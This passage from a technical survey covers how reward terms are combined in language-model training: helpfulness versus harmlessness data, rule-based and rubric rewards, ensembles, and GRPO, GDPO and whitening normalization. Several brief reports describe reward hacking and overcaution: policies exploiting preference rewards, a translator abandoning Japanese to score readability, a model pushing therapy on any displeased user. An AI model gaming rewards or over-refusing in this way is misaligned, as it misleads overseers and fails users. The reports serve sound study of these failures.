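With equal shares of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, the answer wins 55% of comparisons, so it leads by 0.2 points under the Bradley-Terry model. If helpfulness judgements make up less than about 43% of the data, the refusal leads. Two separate reward models would put the answer ahead by 2.2 points on helpfulness and the refusal ahead by 1.4 points on harmlessness. The pooled lead of 0.2 hides this conflict, because a pair that everybody found about equally good could have the same lead. To change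 the balance, a developer has to retrain the pooled model, but with separate models only has to change a weight.

In an early study at the AI company Anthropic, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of the proportions. They asked crowdworkers to chat with a model and choose the more helpful of two responses. In separate conversations, the workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The researchers trained reward models on mixtures that ran from all helpfulness to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%, each with about 42,000 comparisons. Reward models trained on only one kind of data did significantly worse than chance on the other, which means the two sets of judgements often conflicted.

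Larger reward models were less sensitive to the mixture. The team also kept the data fixed and raised the weight on the harmlessness part of the training loss from 1 to 10. This lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Bai and colleagues suggest that a large model may first identify the kind of conversation it is scoring and then apply the matching standard. That is possible when the two datasets contain different kinds of prompts, but it would not help with the borderline request above, where both groups judged the same pair.

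Some policies trained in this project recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure, and the pooled score did not reveal the problem. The team found the cause by scoring helpfulness and harmlessness prompts separately. The policy's harmlessness scores were at the top end of the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. Separate reward models would have made the imbalance easier to see, but the data would still have contained little guidance on what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. Workers had picked out the more harmful responses, so a flat refusal scored well.

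Some developers still train on a single general score. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after its initial training on text, uses one public reward model with a length penalty, which lowers the score of an overlong response only if that score is positive. Results also depended on the choice of prompts. With a more varied set, which was hard for the reward model to score reliably, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.

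### Responses, sentences and rules

A developer also has to decide what each reward should score. One score for a whole response is the simplest choice, but it doesn't show which part of a long answer was wrong. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked annotators to mark the faulty passages in answers to factual questions. They trained three reward models from these marks. One scored the relevance of each part of a sentence, one scored the factual accuracy of each sentence, and one scored the completeness of the whole answer. The reward at token $t$ is

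$$r_t = \sum_k\sum_j \mathbb{1}(t=T^k_j)\,w_k R_k(x,y,j) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $T^k_j$ is the last token of the $j$th segment that reward model $k$ scores, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere. Each score thus arrives as soon as its segment ends. Training with these rewards reduced all three kinds of error more than training with a single reward for overall preference. Annotators also agreed more often about specific errors than about which of two answers was better overall.

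A second experiment, by Wu and colleagues, isolates the effect of reward timing. They trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic text, using an automatic toxicity score. One version received a single reward at the end. The other was rewarded after each sentence for any fall in toxicity and penalized for any rise. These changes add up to the toxicity at the start minus the toxicity at the end, so without discounting the two versions have the same total reward apart from a constant, and the same best policy. The average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards, which also kept the text more fluent. Since both versions had the same goal, the advantage of the sentence rewards must have come from easier learning. They did require more calls to the toxicity scorer.

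Scoring segments can also change what the model is trained to do. If accuracy is scored for every sentence but completeness only once for the whole answer, a ten-sentence answer receives ten accuracy scores and one completeness score. In an example from the same paper, a relevant and correct sentence earns 0.8 points, while completeness earns 0.3 for the whole answer. Unless another term discourages length, such a reward encourages the model to add correct sentences whether or not the user needs them.

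Rules are useful when a developer knows exactly what the model should do. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a method from OpenAI that breaks a safety policy into simple statements, such as "Response contains a short apology" or a statement that the response judges the user. A language model acts as the grader and estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true. The total reward is

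$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\phi_i(x,y),$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. The weights come from a fit to synthetic responses whose correct ranking is known from the policy. Researchers had to label just 518 responses by hand, which they used to improve the grader's instructions. The quality of the grader mattered a great deal, with average accuracy on the statements rising from 44% for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest.

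The rule-based method scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety and usefulness and is low if either one is low, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety judgements and 95.8 for training for helpfulness alone. The annotators who made the safety judgements filled gaps in their instructions with their own habits. Some preferred responses about self-harm that gave the number of a US hotline, which is no use to people in other countries. With rules, the developer can correct such a mistake by rewriting a statement and refitting the weights, without collecting new human preferences.

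More recent methods write separate rules for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes a list of criteria for a question, marks each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and gives it a weight. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which applies the idea to questions about images, checks whether a response meets each criterion, with $s_j$ equal to 1 or 0, and computes

$$R_{\text{rub}} = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

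It then combines this score with a reward for the correct final answer. A response that meets criteria with weights of 5 and 3 but misses one with a weight of 1 scores 8/9. Because the weights are divided by their total, the same essential criterion, with a weight of 5, counts for 5/9 of the score in this list but only a quarter in a list whose weights total 20.

### What training on the sum produces

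During training, a program adds up the weighted scores of each sampled response. The algorithm compares each total with a baseline to get the advantage, then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. In GRPO, which *DeepSeek-R1* used, the baseline is the average total of a group of responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16.

If the training includes a KL penalty, we can write down the distribution it is supposed to reach. Fix a prompt, let $R(y)=\sum_i w_i r_i(y)$, and define

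$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$R(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z.$$

Substituting this into the quantity that training maximizes, we get

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\Big[R(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] = \beta\log Z-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

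The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\sum_i \frac{w_i r_i(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The weights and $\beta$ appear only as the ratios $w_i/\beta$, so doubling every weight has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Readers can infer little from a published list of weights about how far the rewards should move a model unless the developer also publishes $\beta$.

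The formula also lets a high score on one objective offset a low score on another. Take weights of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, with $\beta=0.2$. Response A scores 2 on helpfulness and 1 on safety, for a total of 1.6. Response B scores 5 and −3, for a total of 1.8. If the reference model produces them equally often, the best policy produces B about $e^{0.2/0.2}\approx 2.7$ times as often as A, despite its much lower safety score. Two thirds of a point of helpfulness makes up for each lost point of safety, however unsafe the response already is. Developers who find some safety scores unacceptable however helpful the response is need a product, a threshold or a limit.

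The reference model offers some protection. If it produces B one hundredth as often as A, B makes up only about 2.6% of the outputs that are either A or B after training. But lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 raises that share to 35%.

Since the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, the best policy for a weighted sum is also a product of policies trained on the separate rewards:

$$\pi^* \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\prod_i\Big(\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^{w_i},$$

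where $\pi_i$ is the best policy for reward $i$ alone with the same $\beta$. This gives a way to test the theory. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, trained small language models on one reward each, combined their next-token probabilities using this formula, and compared the result with a model trained on the weighted sum. For mathematics problems with rewards for correctness and length, the prediction was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained model's accuracy and 15 tokens of its average response length. The best single-reward model was off by up to 10 points or 88 tokens.

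For sums of learned reward models, the predictions recovered between 78% and 108% of the reward gained by actual training, and they were always closer to the trained model's distribution than the reference model was. The formula worked less well for models trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of response pairs. After an adjustment for strength, the predicted rewards were about right, but only 13 of the 32 predicted distributions were closer to the trained model than the reference model was. Most of these tests used models with 0.6 billion parameters, and combining probabilities one token at a time only approximates the formula for whole responses. The results suggest that the formula is a good guide to the effect of training on a sum of rewards, at least for small models that learn from their own responses.

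Many training recipes don't maximize a fixed weighted sum of rewards with a KL penalty. A developer may leave out the penalty. The best policy then puts all its probability on the responses with the highest weighted total, and the trained model's distribution depends on when training stops. Some algorithms also rescale the rewards, which changes what the weights mean.

### What recent recipes add together

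*DeepSeek-R1*, now a common starting point for reasoning models, uses a simple sum of accuracy, format and language consistency rewards, but its final training stage also follows a schedule. That stage lasted 1,700 steps and included general instructions and preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because longer training on those rewards led the model to exploit them. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, while the safety reward model also scored the reasoning. How long a reward is active and what text it covers can matter as much as its weight.

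*Magistral* (2025), a report on the French company Mistral's first reasoning model, lists the value of each reward term. A response in the wrong format gets 0, and the program does not grade it further. A correctly formatted response gets 0.1, plus 0.9 if the answer is right. It gets another 0.1 if the problem, reasoning and answer are all in the same language, and loses up to 0.1 as it approaches the maximum length. The developers removed the KL penalty, arguing that the model moved far from the reference model anyway and that keeping a copy of the reference wasn't worth the computation.

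*FEVO* (2025), which trains models for finance, gives 2.0 for a right answer in the right format, −1.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −2.0 for the wrong format. It subtracts another 0.5 if neither Chinese nor English makes up enough of the response. *OmniSapiens* (2026), a model for interpreting social behaviour, uses

$$r = 0.8\,r_{\text{task}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.75\,r_{\text{length}},$$

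where the length term penalizes overlong responses.

To compare these numbers, we can check whether the minor terms can ever outweigh a right answer. The table covers responses in the correct format. We assume that the accuracy and format rewards in *DeepSeek-R1* are each 0 or 1, and for *OmniSapiens* we use a classification task and leave out the length term.

| Recipe | Lowest total for a right answer | Highest total for a wrong answer |
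|---|---|---|
| *Magistral* | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| *FEVO* | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| *OmniSapiens* | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 2 | 2 |

In the first two recipes, a right answer always beats a wrong one, and style and length only decide between responses that are equally correct. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a right answer with none of its reasoning in the target language would tie with a wrong answer with all of its reasoning in that language, although responses that extreme are probably rare. In *OmniSapiens*, whether a right answer always wins depends on the size of the length penalty. A length term of −1 would subtract 0.75 points, nearly as much as the 0.8 that a right answer adds.

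The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger mixture, with 34 scores and penalties grouped into 16 panels, for a model that transcribes document pages. A component's influence depends on its weight within its panel and the panel's weight in the total. A separate factor reduces the credit for content when an output is far too long or too short. The developers decided against also subtracting a penalty for short outputs, because an empty page could then score higher than a half-finished one. With a sum this large, it is useful to calculate the total for a few absurd outputs before training.

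*LongWriter-Zero* (2025) trains a model to write very long texts, using equally weighted rewards for length, writing quality and format. It averages the advantages computed from each reward instead of the raw rewards, so that the reward with the largest values doesn't dominate.

Equal weights are common. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared them with three unequal weightings when training language models to write process models, which are formal descriptions of workflows. The training used separate rewards for syntax, meaning and ease of understanding, and each unequal weighting gave one of these rewards 60% of the weight. Equal weights did better on every dimension, including syntax, where they scored 0.926 and the version that emphasized syntax scored 0.662.

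An ordinary trade-off can't explain this because, leaving any KL penalty aside, a policy that is worse on every objective than another available policy can't maximize a sum with positive weights. The unequal weights must have made training less successful at finding good policies. *SAVeR$^2$*, the safety project mentioned at the start, also had unstable training with unequal weights. Both results show that weights affect the learning process as well as the goal, though they don't show that equal weights reflect what users want.

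Closed laboratories reveal much less. OpenAI released code and example data for its rule-based rewards, but Mu and colleagues used a simplified safety policy in their experiments and noted that a production policy should cover many more kinds of harmful content. Outsiders generally don't know the full list of rewards, their weights, the strength of any KL penalty or the mixture of prompts for the current commercial models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so they can't make a table like the one above for them.

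### Weights that change with the prompt

A fixed weight on brevity may suit a question about a date and spoil a request for a short story. One solution is a gating network, a small network that reads the prompt $x$ and outputs the weights:

$$R(x,y)=\sum_i g_i(x)\,r_i(x,y), \qquad g_i(x)\ge 0,\quad \sum_i g_i(x)=1.$$

ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, has a separate output for each objective and a gating network that learns from people's overall preferences how much weight to give each output for a given prompt. The separate scores stay available, so others can combine them differently. Hamidieh and colleagues, for example, used its helpfulness and harmlessness outputs as two separate rewards.

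For any single prompt, the gated score is a weighted sum, so the closed-form optimum applies with $g_i(x)$ in place of $w_i$. For this to hold, the gate must take only the prompt as input. If it also took the response, the language model could learn to write responses that shift the weight towards the rewards on which they score highly.

When a gate sets different weights for different prompts, training can reject changes that would together improve every score. Suppose the gate gives helpfulness and safety weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for a poem, and 0.2 and 0.8 for a medical question. For the poem, training would reject a change that gains 1 point of safety and loses 0.3 of helpfulness, because the weighted total falls by 0.04. For the medical question, it would reject a change that gains 3 points of helpfulness and loses 0.9 of safety, because the weighted total falls by 0.12. Making both changes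 would gain 2.7 points of helpfulness and 0.1 of safety across the two prompts. Whether rejecting them is a real loss depends on what the scores mean. If a point of safety matters more in a medical answer than in a poem, the different weights are justified, and adding the scores across prompts is misleading.

A gate can also be a hand-written switch. *DeepSeek-R1* scored responses to each general prompt for either helpfulness or safety, which amounts to weights of 1 and 0. OpenAI's rule-based method uses different sets of features for prompts that call for a firm refusal, a gentle refusal or a normal answer. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (Kim and Seo, 2024) uses one formula for open-ended questions and another for questions with a definite answer. The first rewards long, relevant responses without repetition. The second replaces the reward for length with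 one for similarity to a reference answer. These formulas multiply the features instead of adding them, but the switch would work the same way for sums.

Kim and Seo judged the results with a much larger reward model. The version with the switch followed that model's scores more consistently during training than versions that applied one formula to every prompt. Rewarding length alone helped for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then made the responses worse. If a prompt is misclassified, a hard switch applies the wrong formula to it. GPT-4 sorted the questions in this study, and the researchers agreed with about 83% of its decisions in a sample of 100.

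### Several estimates of one objective

Developers also combine reward models that all estimate the same objective, to reduce error. Such a group is called an ensemble. The arithmetic can be the same as for a mixture of objectives, but disagreement within an ensemble is a sign of error. If three helpfulness models score a response 2, 2 and 8, the 8 is probably a mistake, whereas the same scores for brevity, safety and helpfulness may all be right.

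Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine an ensemble. The first takes the mean, the second takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R = \text{mean}_j(R_j)-\lambda\,\text{var}_j(R_j).$$

Suppose three reward models give one response scores of 2, 2 and 8, and give another response three scores of 3. With $\lambda=0.5$, the first response has a mean of 4, a minimum of 2 and a penalized score of 0, while the second gets 3 under every rule. The first response therefore ranks higher under the mean but lower under the other two rules. A model trained on the mean can still exploit one faulty reward model if that model's error is large enough.

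The experiments used five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement, and in some runs the researchers made 25% of the training labels wrong to imitate human disagreement. They first tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final result by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels and very many samples, selecting by the mean score eventually made responses worse, but selecting by either of the two cautious rules did not.

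In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented the same decline with a KL penalty of only 0.01, while a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. Four or five reward models were enough to get most of the benefit.

There is a simple reason for diminishing returns. If each of $k$ reward models has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the mean's error is

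$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\Big).$$

With $\rho=0.5$, five models reduce the variance to $0.6\sigma^2$, and adding more models cannot bring it below $0.5\sigma^2$. The disagreement penalty also does not catch mistakes that all the models share. Coste and colleagues trained their reward models on the same data, starting from the same pretrained network, so the models could easily share mistakes. Bai and colleagues raised a similar concern about their own checks, in which they trained the policy with one reward model and evaluated it with another trained on separate data.

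In a later experiment, Hamidieh and colleagues combined policies trained on different reward models, which by the product formula is equivalent to adding the reward models' scores. They used five small reward models from one family to predict the result of training on the family's 8-billion-parameter model, and fitted the mixing coefficients to a small sample of the larger model's scores. The combined policy gained as much reward as a policy trained on the larger model, and was closer to that policy than a second policy trained on the larger model was. Reward models from other groups gave a less accurate prediction.

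A developer can use ensembles and weighted objectives together by combining the estimates of each objective first and applying the reward weights afterwards:

$$R(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\big[\text{mean}_j\,R_{ij}(x,y)-\lambda_i\,\text{var}_j\,R_{ij}(x,y)\big],$$

where $R_{ij}$ is the $j$th estimate of objective $i$. Applying the disagreement penalty across all the scores at once would punish a response for being much better on one objective than on another, even if every score were accurate.

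## How scale, correlation and difficulty change the effect of the weights

The effect of a reward's weight depends on the reward's scale. If helpfulness has a weight of 1 and brevity has a weight of 2, one point of brevity adds as much to the total as two points of helpfulness, but this means little until we know how large a point is on each scale. If a developer starts scoring brevity out of 100 instead of out of 1 without changing its weight, brevity counts for a hundred times as much as before.

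The range of possible scores isn't a reliable guide to a reward's influence. A helpfulness score may run from 0 to 10 and still differ by only 0.1 among the responses a model actually gives to a prompt. The spread of those responses matters more, and the usual measure of it is the standard deviation, $\sigma$. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, make this visible by writing each reward as $r_k=\mu_k+\sigma_k z_k$, where $\mu_k$ is its mean and $z_k$ is a standardized score with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With weights included, the sum becomes

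$$\sum_k w_k r_k=\sum_k w_k\mu_k+\sum_k (w_k\sigma_k)\,z_k.$$

The first term on the right is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect how those responses compare. In standardized units, the effective weight of a reward is therefore $w_k\sigma_k$. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5 and the developer gives both a weight of 1, their effective weights are 1 and 5, and the second reward accounts for 25/26, or 96%, of the variance of the total reward. Weights of 1 and 0.2 would give them equal influence.

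Sometimes a reward with a large spread should have a large influence. If the rewards are sums of money, one that varies by thousands of dollars should outweigh one that varies by pennies. However, the spread of a reward model's scores can depend on how its developers trained it, and some of that spread may be noise.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind *DeepSeek-R1*, adds a second layer of rescaling. It works as follows:

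1. For each prompt, the current model samples a group of $G$ responses, often between 4 and 16.
2. Every reward function scores every response, and the program adds the weighted scores to get a total $R_j$ for response $j$.
3. The program subtracts the group's average total and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the advantage:

$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

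4. Every token in response $j$ receives the advantage $A_j$, and the update limits how much a token's change in probability can add to the training objective.

Older algorithms trained a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation.

Four responses with totals of 1, 2, 2 and 3 get advantages of −1.22, 0, 0 and 1.22. Totals of 10, 20, 20 and 30 give the same advantages, so multiplying every weight by ten changes nothing, even if training includes a KL penalty. Only the ratios between the weights matter, and the spreads of the rewards still distort those ratios.

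Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) calculated in *MO-GRPO* that, for uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between a reward and the GRPO advantage equals the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. In one of their simulations, three rewards depended on the same underlying value but had very different amounts of noise. The noisiest reward dominated the raw sum, and GRPO found a worse policy than a method that put the rewards on the same scale.

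Ichihara and colleagues also trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward had the larger spread. Under GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. One of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability. An outside language model preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's in only 35.6% of comparisons. When the researchers standardized each reward before adding them, the figure rose to 68.8%.

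### Normalizing each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, January 2026) proposed nearly the same remedy and tested it much more widely. It starts from a small example with two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on two checks. If the responses have totals of 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, so passing both checks has no more effect on training than passing one.

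GDPO standardizes each reward within the group and only then adds:

$$A_j=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j}-\text{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}.$$

With totals of 0 and 2, each check contributes −0.71 to the first advantage and 0.71 to the second, so the advantages become −1.41 and 1.41. With totals of 0 and 1, they stay at −0.71 and 0.71. The last step standardizes the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this step, training occasionally failed to converge.

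The lost distinction in this example comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the total, not from the addition. If GRPO only subtracted the average, the two cases would give advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), who train image-captioning models in *BalCapRL*, object to the addition itself, because two captions with the same total get the same advantage however different their separate scores are. But a designer who chooses a weighted sum has declared such captions equally good. GDPO also ranks the responses in a group by a weighted sum, with different weights, so it can produce ties too. Liu and colleagues give the example of three responses that each pass exactly one of two checks, and say that GDPO gives them nonzero advantages. With equal weights, however, each response's two standardized scores cancel, and all three advantages are zero, as they are under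 GRPO.

The practical case for GDPO therefore rests on experiments. In the first, Liu and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to call software tools, using 4,000 examples and four responses per prompt. A format reward was 0 or 1, and a correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. Averaged over five runs, GDPO raised the smaller model's accuracy on a public benchmark from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8%, and the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%. The gains for the larger model were 1.7 and 0.6 percentage points. When they removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, accuracy fell slightly, to 29.3%, and 0% of outputs were correctly formatted.

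The second experiment used competition mathematics problems and gave one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Each training group had 16 responses. The table gives accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school competition, with the share of responses over the length limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
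| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Both methods made the models far more concise and lowered their accuracy on AIME, but GDPO lowered it less. Across the three models and five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten comparisons, less accurate in four and equal in one, and it had fewer overlong responses in all fifteen. In a third experiment, on programming with two rewards, GDPO passed more tests on all four benchmarks. When a third reward was added for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but GDPO produced fewer errors and fewer overlong responses.

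Later tests by others gave less uniform results. Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calling with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. GDPO had a higher average accuracy on unseen tasks with three rewards (0.446 against 0.397), but GRPO was level or slightly ahead with two and four. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training runs, lists four failed attempts to use GDPO variants. None of them beat a baseline that gave the secondary rewards only when the answer was correct. One run ran out of memory, which is weak evidence against the formula, but the book's explanation is that separate normalization diluted the correctness signal among the other rewards.

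### When changing a weight does very little

Liu and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to test whether halving a weight halves an objective's importance when normalization puts the rewards on a common scale. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight in steps, then repeated the sweep with a length reward that the model received only if its answer was also correct. The table shows GDPO's results on AIME.

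| Length weight | Ordinary length reward: accuracy | Over limit | Length reward only if correct: accuracy | Over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.50 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

With the ordinary reward, cutting the weight from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed the model's behaviour. GRPO showed the same pattern, with 2.1% of responses over the limit at a weight of 1 and 2.3% at 0.5. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in difficulty, since any model can learn to stop before 4,000 tokens but solving more competition problems is hard. In training runs with equal weights, the smallest model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell.

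Another reason is how GRPO normalizes rewards. If none of the 16 responses solves a problem, only the length reward varies. The total is then the length weight times the length reward, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. On that problem, a weight of 0.25 pushes the model toward short responses as strongly as a weight of 1. GDPO doesn't cancel the weight at this stage, so the difficulty of the two objectives must explain more of the effect there.

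Giving the length reward only when the answer is correct removes the easy reward for short wrong answers. With equal weights, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, but the share of responses over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight also had more effect than before, though most of the change on AIME came between weights of 1 and 0.75. This reward is a gate, one of several nonlinear rules that can replace a plain sum.

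### The weights that GDPO actually applies

Standardizing first has a cost, which appears when we multiply out the formula. Up to a constant that is the same for every response in the group, GDPO's advantage is

$$\sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k(x)}\,r_{k,j},$$

where $\sigma_k(x)$ is the standard deviation of reward $k$ among the responses to prompt $x$. Olaleye and colleagues prove that, if we treat these standard deviations as fixed, GDPO optimizes this reweighted sum and not the one the designer wrote. The weights differ from prompt to prompt, and a reward gets more weight wherever the responses barely differ on it.

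This can reverse the ranking of a right and a wrong answer. In the following invented group, correctness and style both have a weight of 1.

| Response | Correctness | Style | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.61 | 0.80 | −0.36 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.80 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.68 | 1.68 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 | −0.93 | −0.87 |

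The designer's weighted sum is more than twice as high for response 1 as for response 2. But the standard deviation in this group is only 0.06 for style and 0.58 for correctness, so GDPO gives a point of style about ten times the weight of a point of correctness. As a result, it makes the correct response less likely and the wrong one more likely.

The effect is smaller for rewards that can only be 0 or 1. In a group of four, such a reward has a standard deviation of either 0.50 or 0.58 unless all the responses agree, in which case it contributes nothing. The distortion can be larger in larger groups. With 16 responses, the standard deviation is 0.25 if one response passes and 0.52 if eight do, so a rare success gets about twice the weight. This helps when only one response has solved a hard problem. But a length check that 15 of the 16 responses pass gets the same extra weight, although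 there is little left to learn from it.

Rare successes also concentrate the update on a few responses. If one response in 16 scores 1 and the others score 0, standardization gives the first an advantage of 3.75 and each of the others −0.25, so the one success accounts for half of the total absolute advantage. Bai and colleagues replace standardization with a method based on rank. They sort the responses, compress large gaps between neighbouring scores with a logarithm, and map the resulting positions onto a normal distribution. In their training runs, this spread the advantages more evenly over each group.

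### Correlated rewards

Even when all rewards are on the same scale, two rewards that mostly measure the same thing strengthen each other's effect. Suppose a developer standardizes an accuracy reward and a format reward and weights them 1 and 0.3, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. The covariance of the weighted sum with accuracy is $1+0.3\times0.8=1.24$, and its covariance with format is $0.3+1\times0.8=1.10$. The sum follows format almost as closely as accuracy because both terms include what the two rewards share.

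Such correlations are common when a developer gives secondary rewards only for good answers, since all the rewards are then zero for bad ones. Whether to correct for them depends on the purpose of the weights. If the developer values each unit of accuracy at 1 and each unit of format at 0.3, summing the raw rewards with those weights is right whatever the correlation. But the correlation interferes if the weight of 0.3 is meant to limit the influence of what is distinctive about format.

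Olaleye and colleagues adopt the second reading. Their method, WAS-PO, applies a transformation called whitening, which turns the standardized rewards into uncorrelated components while keeping each component as close as possible to its own reward. It then applies the weights to the components. For two rewards with weights $a>b>0$ and correlation $\rho$, this is equivalent to giving the original standardized rewards the weights

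$$v_1=\frac12\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{1+\rho}}+\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right),\qquad v_2=\frac12\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{1+\rho}}-\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right).$$

The second weight is negative when its second fraction is larger than its first. Squaring both and rearranging gives the condition

$$\rho>\frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}.$$

When the correlation is above this threshold, the method trains the model to do worse on the reward with the lighter weight. For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55, and at a correlation of 0.98 the effective weights are 2.94 and −2.01. When two rewards are nearly identical, only their difference distinguishes the heavier one, and increasing that difference means lowering the lighter one.

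This happened in an experiment on school mathematics. The accuracy reward had a weight of 1. The format reward had a weight of 0.3 and was given only for correct answers introduced by a set phrase. Early in training, the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98, so correct answers without the phrase received the largest advantages, and the model learned to omit the phrase. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13, while accuracy kept rising. Under GDPO, both rewards rose.

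On tool calling, WAS-PO achieved a higher weighted training reward than GDPO with three rewards (by 3.8%, ahead in all seven runs) and with four (by 3.9%, ahead in all three runs), but with two rewards it was behind in all seven runs. Accuracy on unseen tasks did not improve in any of these settings. It was 0.438 against GDPO's 0.446 with three rewards, and about 0.03 lower with four. Olaleye and colleagues don't recommend the method for improving accuracy. WAS-PO also calculates means and standard deviations over the whole batch instead of for each prompt, and they separated this change from whitening only in the experiment with two rewards.

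Bai and colleagues also used whitening to train the LongCat-Flash model, but with equal weights. If $a=b$, the formulas above give $v_1=v_2=a/\sqrt{1+\rho}$, so whitening two equally spread rewards rescales their sum without changing their balance. Three of the four kinds of task in that project had just two rewards, so for those tasks whitening mainly changed how strongly the task as a whole affected training.

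### Objectives that the model has already learned

Developers can also change the weights during training. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models learn different objectives at different speeds. In its tool-calling runs, the correctness reward levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward was still low. The remaining differences in correctness were then mostly noise. GDPO would enlarge this noise to the same size as the useful differences in format.

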